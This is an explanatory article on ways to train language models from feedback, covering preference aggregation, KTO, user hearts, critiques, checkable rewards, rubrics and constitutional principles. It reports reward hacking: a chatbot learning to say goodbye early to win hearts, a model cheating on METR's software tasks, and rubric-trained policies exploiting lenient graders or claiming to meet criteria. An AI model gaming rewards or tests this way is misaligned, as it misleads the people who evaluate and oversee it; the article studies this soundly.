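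Personalisation avoids a compromise by giving different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, so that a user can count as both a student and a parent, for example. It guarantees that no fixed mix of answers would be much better than the policy for any group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they turned into one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning it got about 93% of the value that the best fixed mix would have given it. Under ordinary Nash learning, the distortion was 1.28, or about 78% of that value.

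Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than open-ended conversation. The developer must also name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Learning the preferences of small groups takes many comparisons overall, because a group that makes up 1% of users supplies only 1% of them. If group membership doesn't predict people's tastes, the old worst-case limit applies again. Brodkey and colleagues show that the method comes close to the best possible result when nearly all members of a group share a favourite, so its performance depends heavily on how well the groups match people's tastes. Information about users can also make a model more deferential, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with user profiles. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences may conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

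Developers could instead choose a voting rule deliberately. A common requirement is that an answer should win if it beats every other answer in majority votes. Nash learning ensures this, but the Borda count doesn't. Developers could also choose to maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. An explicit rule lets outsiders see and criticise the choice, but it still relies on the same comparisons and can't supply information missing from them.

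Ratings do supply some of this information. With enough data, a model trained to predict ratings directly will learn their average, and in the first example it would choose B. But people use scales differently, and one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's slider has this problem and that rating takes more mental effort than choosing. Someone also has to decide whose ratings to average.

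### How a majority preference becomes the only answer

Even if everyone accepts the score, training can exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the starting model writes each equally often. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy writes A rather than B with odds of exp(1/β) to 1. It writes A 73% of the time when β is 1, matching the split in opinion, but 88% when β is 0.5 and over 99.99% when β is 0.1.

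| People who prefer A | Outputs at β = 1 | Outputs at β = 0.5 | Outputs at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 73% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% |

At a low β, the policy almost always gives the answer that 55% of people prefer. This happens even when the optimisation works correctly, because the objective rewards the highest-scoring answer and not variety. Even at a β of 1, the policy may not match the split in people's preferences, because its outputs also depend on the starting model. If the starting model already writes A 90% of the time, the trained policy will write A 96% of the time.

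Uniform answers are no loss when a question has one right answer. They matter more for a poem, a business idea or a moral question, especially if millions of people ask the same model. In an extreme case reported by Raychev and colleagues, nearly all the stories opened with the same line.

This calculation shows that RLHF can reduce variety, but it doesn't show that RLHF explains all the sameness in current chatbots. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and developers often train them on answers written by other models. Supervised fine-tuning may narrow the range of answers before RLHF begins, and Liu and colleagues cite work that found variety hard to maintain at that stage too. Zhang and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't separate these causes. To separate them, researchers have to give the same prompts to one model before and after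 each stage of training.

Their study does show that the models could still express other values when asked. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same prompt, at least one reflected traditional values 15% of the time on average, and at least one emphasised security 30% of the time. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when Zhang and colleagues asked for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably have this effect.

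A narrow range of answers also limits what later training can learn, because raters cannot record a preference for values that none of the answers reflect. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards each end of the two scales with four methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning. All four worked poorly with ordinary candidate answers, even when 21 different models had written them, but improved substantially with varied answers from a single model. On-policy data could make this worse, because earlier training may already have narrowed the range of answers the policy produces.

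Zhang and colleagues used the new way of sampling to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see how people disagree about a single prompt. A developer who fits one score to all of these comparisons still gets a model that mostly gives the majority's answer. To use the variety in the data, the developer also has to change how training combines people's choices, or give different users different answers.

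## Can rubrics, checkable rewards or written principles replace pairwise preferences?

A preference pair records which of two answers a person chose, but not why they chose it or whether either answer was any good. Developers can collect more detailed feedback, such as a mark on the sentence that is wrong. They can also use a program, a checklist or written principles to judge answers instead of asking raters about each one. Each method solves a different part of the problem, but they all still need human judgement, because somebody has to write the tests, criteria or principles.

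### Thumbs up, thumbs down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer on its own, so it can record that an answer is bad even if the alternative was worse. DPO cannot learn from these labels because its loss needs two answers to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss that needs only one. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

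Let r be log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which measures how far training has raised an answer's probability, and let z be the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. With the default settings, the loss is:

liked answer: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

disliked answer: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Before training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. With β at 0.1, a liked answer with r at 10 and z at 2 has a loss of 0.31. If z also rises to 10, the loss returns to 0.5. The policy therefore doesn't reduce the loss by drifting so far from the starting model that z rises as fast as r.

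To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs, treating every chosen answer as liked and every rejected one as disliked. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO on this data solved 53.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO. In another test they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO still won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, against 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so the safer conclusion is that KTO matched DPO on this test.

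KTO gives little weight to examples that conflict sharply with what the policy has already learned. This protects it from mislabelled examples but may also make it skip difficult ones. When people disagree about an answer, the loss moves the policy towards the majority's choice, so KTO does not help people whose preferences are in the minority.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can add to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. They then trained Llama 3 70B with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

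| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, whereas OpenAI changed several things at once in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Meta's experiment is therefore better evidence that user approval itself can distort a model.

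### Marked passages and written critiques

Scoring the parts of an answer separately makes it clear which part training should change. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that explains how altitude affects boiling water in two sentences, the first wrong and the second right. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. A reward model for factual accuracy gives the first sentence −0.5 and the second +0.5, so training can discourage the first and encourage the second.

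Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information in answers to questions. This took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. Annotators agreed more often about the errors than about which answer was better, although they rarely marked exactly the same words. A policy trained with a separate reward model for each type of error made fewer errors of every type than one trained on preferences. The three rewards conflicted, so the developer still had to choose how to weight them.

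They also trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text. Rewarding each sentence lowered the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081, while giving one reward for the whole text lowered it only to 0.130. The same classifier supplied the rewards and measured the results, so its errors may explain part of the gap. Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Feedback that relies on raters to mark errors also misses the errors they don't notice.

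A written critique can describe what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it. Users are unlikely to write one for every question, so the model has to learn to answer well without it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to achieve this with Llama 3.1 8B. In both, the model answers, receives a critique and revises its answer. One method trains it to produce the revised answer on the first attempt, and the other trains it to predict the critique.

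If the critiques are so good that every revision is correct, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. For the method that imitates revisions, Song and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the first attempts instead. If a quarter of those attempts were correct, each correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75 rather than 0.

The table gives results for answers written without a critique. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. For LitBench, models write short stories, which an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10.

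| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Imitating revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, the method that imitates revisions did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, and some of the gain may come from its greater knowledge. The experiment does not show how much critiques from people would help. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques.

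### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks a program can replace the rater. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check that a reply has fewer than 100 words. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Unlike a preference label, it is based on whether the answer is correct, so flattery doesn't affect it. Once the test exists, checking another answer takes almost no effort.

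A checkable reward covers only what a program can verify. A program can confirm that a reply has fewer than 100 words, but not that it is worth reading. When the Olmo team trained a model only on checkable instructions, its chat replies were judged worse. A pass-or-fail check of the final answer also rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that addresses this by also penalising faulty steps in mathematical reasoning.

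A model may also pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

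| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same work by the model. A program that checked only the test result would count the cheating as success. METR had to decide what each task allowed and look for violations to reach the lowest figure, which requires the kind of judgement that an automatic check was supposed to remove.

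METR evaluated a finished model, so its results do not show that training on checkable rewards taught the model to cheat. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. But a training program that fails to detect a cheat rewards it as much as an honest solution.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics extend this kind of grading to questions without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI models medical and scientific questions with reference answers and had them write 7 to 20 criteria for each. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

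Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn. An LLM judge reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a loose, clean covering (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending ice (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No |
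| Score | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A preference pair would record only that A won, while the rubric also shows that A should mention when to see a doctor. If the pitfall had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the two answers would tie, and B would win if the weight were any lower. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the judge's verdicts. A checkable reward is a rubric with one criterion that a program can verify.

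Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but a single rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. To compare several kinds of reward, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with each and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. All the rubric rows in the table use the single rating.

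| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points to the judge's plain rating, and together they added 12. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. Model-written rubrics matched human-written ones only when the model had seen a reference answer.

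HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit this grader would also have looked better on the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent check. Training with rubrics led to scores up to 7% higher there than training with the judge's plain ratings, compared with up to 31% higher on HealthBench.

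### Do rubric-trained models exploit their graders?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Like Gunjal's team, they work at Scale AI, and some of them worked on both studies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

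Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria when it graded the starting model's answers, so a test before training would have greatly understated the problem.

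The policy's HealthBench score under the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though the training reward kept rising. Under the stronger grader, the score was still improving at the end of training.

Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36.0% of mistakes), assumed an answer had stated something it left out (34.6%), or gave credit for a related but different point (29.4%). In the burn example, a grader might accept "seek help if you are worried" as advice on when to see a doctor.

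Developers who cannot afford a panel could use a second measure from the same study. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. It tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It was smallest within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked, so it could signal when to stop training, which the grader's own reward did not.

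Even a perfect grader cannot enforce a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Judges from the panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

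The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or it avoided a fault. A long answer full of relevant claims could score well even if some of them were wrong. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer could go wrong.

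Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with differently balanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the rubrics' balance caused the decline. They ran each setting only once, and all their judges were language models, which may share biases. Within those limits, the results suggest that a better grader reduces the decline but does not eliminate it. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b more than halved the decline in overall quality in both subjects.

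Researchers are now testing remedies at several stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. This may reduce how much the policy gains from exploiting a single weak criterion, but it cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) deals with answers that earn credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. A program flags such phrases, and a judge regrades the flagged answers with instructions to require supporting text. The paper also reports that after 600 steps of one training run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer be used to rank them.

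### Written principles and AI feedback

A rubric usually applies to one prompt, while constitutional training applies a short list of general principles to every prompt. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, and Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to it.

The original version of constitutional training had two stages. In the first, a model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against a principle and rewrote it, then learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, a model read two answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle drawn at random from a list. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model. Constitutional training therefore still uses pairwise preferences, but a model expresses them instead of a person. It also adds a written reason for each label, and a developer who changes a principle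 can have a model relabel the data cheaply. The reward model can still be wrong, and training can exploit its errors.

General criteria leave much to the judge's discretion. Gunjal and colleagues found that using the same criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than using rubrics written for each question. They tested this in medicine and science, where answers are fairly definite. A principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" probably leaves even more room for interpretation.

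The developer normally chooses the principles, as Anthropic did for its first list. In 2023 Anthropic also experimented with principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped propose and vote on. Public input makes the choice more legitimate, but it brings back the questions of who takes part and how to combine their votes.

Principles also conflict. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and one answer is frank while the other is kind. If 60% of the randomly drawn principles favour frankness, the frank answer wins 60% of the comparisons. With a low β, the trained policy is then almost always frank, just as it would be if 60% of human raters had preferred frankness. Frankness prevails because more principles on the list support it, even if nobody decided that it matters more than kindness. Adding a near-duplicate of one of those principles would strengthen it further.

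Developers can instead set priorities openly. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so OpenAI's own rules take precedence over those of companies that build on its models, and those companies' rules take precedence over users' requests. This ranking determines whose instructions the model should follow, but not what it should do when one set of instructions calls for both frankness and kindness. A strict ranking of values would settle that too, but if frankness ranked first, a trivial gain in frankness would outweigh any amount of hurt. Weighting the values avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the weights, as with a rubric.

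### Coverage, cost and what remains for people to judge

| Feedback | What it covers | Main cost | What a policy can exploit | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs | Anything people can compare | A dollar or more per label | Raters' tastes and the errors they miss | Which answer is better |
| Thumbs or hearts | Whatever users react to | Almost nothing, but reactions are rare | The wish to be pleased | Whether they like an answer |
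| Marked passages | Errors that raters can find | Minutes of work per question | Errors they miss | What counts as an error, and how serious it is |
| Critiques | Most tasks | Careful writing, or a strong model | Mistaken advice | Whether the critique is right |
| Program checks | Tasks with a known answer or a test | Writing the tests | Bugs and gaps in the tests | What counts as cheating |
| Rubrics | Questions whose criteria someone can list | Criteria for each prompt and a capable judge | Lenient grading and missing criteria | Criteria, weights and reference answers |
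| Principles with AI feedback | Anything a model can compare | Less than a cent per label | The judge's biases | Which principles to adopt and which come first |

Program checks depend least on opinion but cover the fewest tasks. Rubrics cover more, but they suit medicine and science better than humour or tact, which few people could write criteria for. Developers can also combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a study in which checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than alone.

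Pairwise comparison also remains useful for testing models trained in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues asked language models to compare whole answers without a checklist, and would not otherwise have discovered that their rubrics had made answers worse. A judge who compares two answers freely can object to a fault that nobody thought to list. A developer who wants to know whether people would object too still has to ask people.
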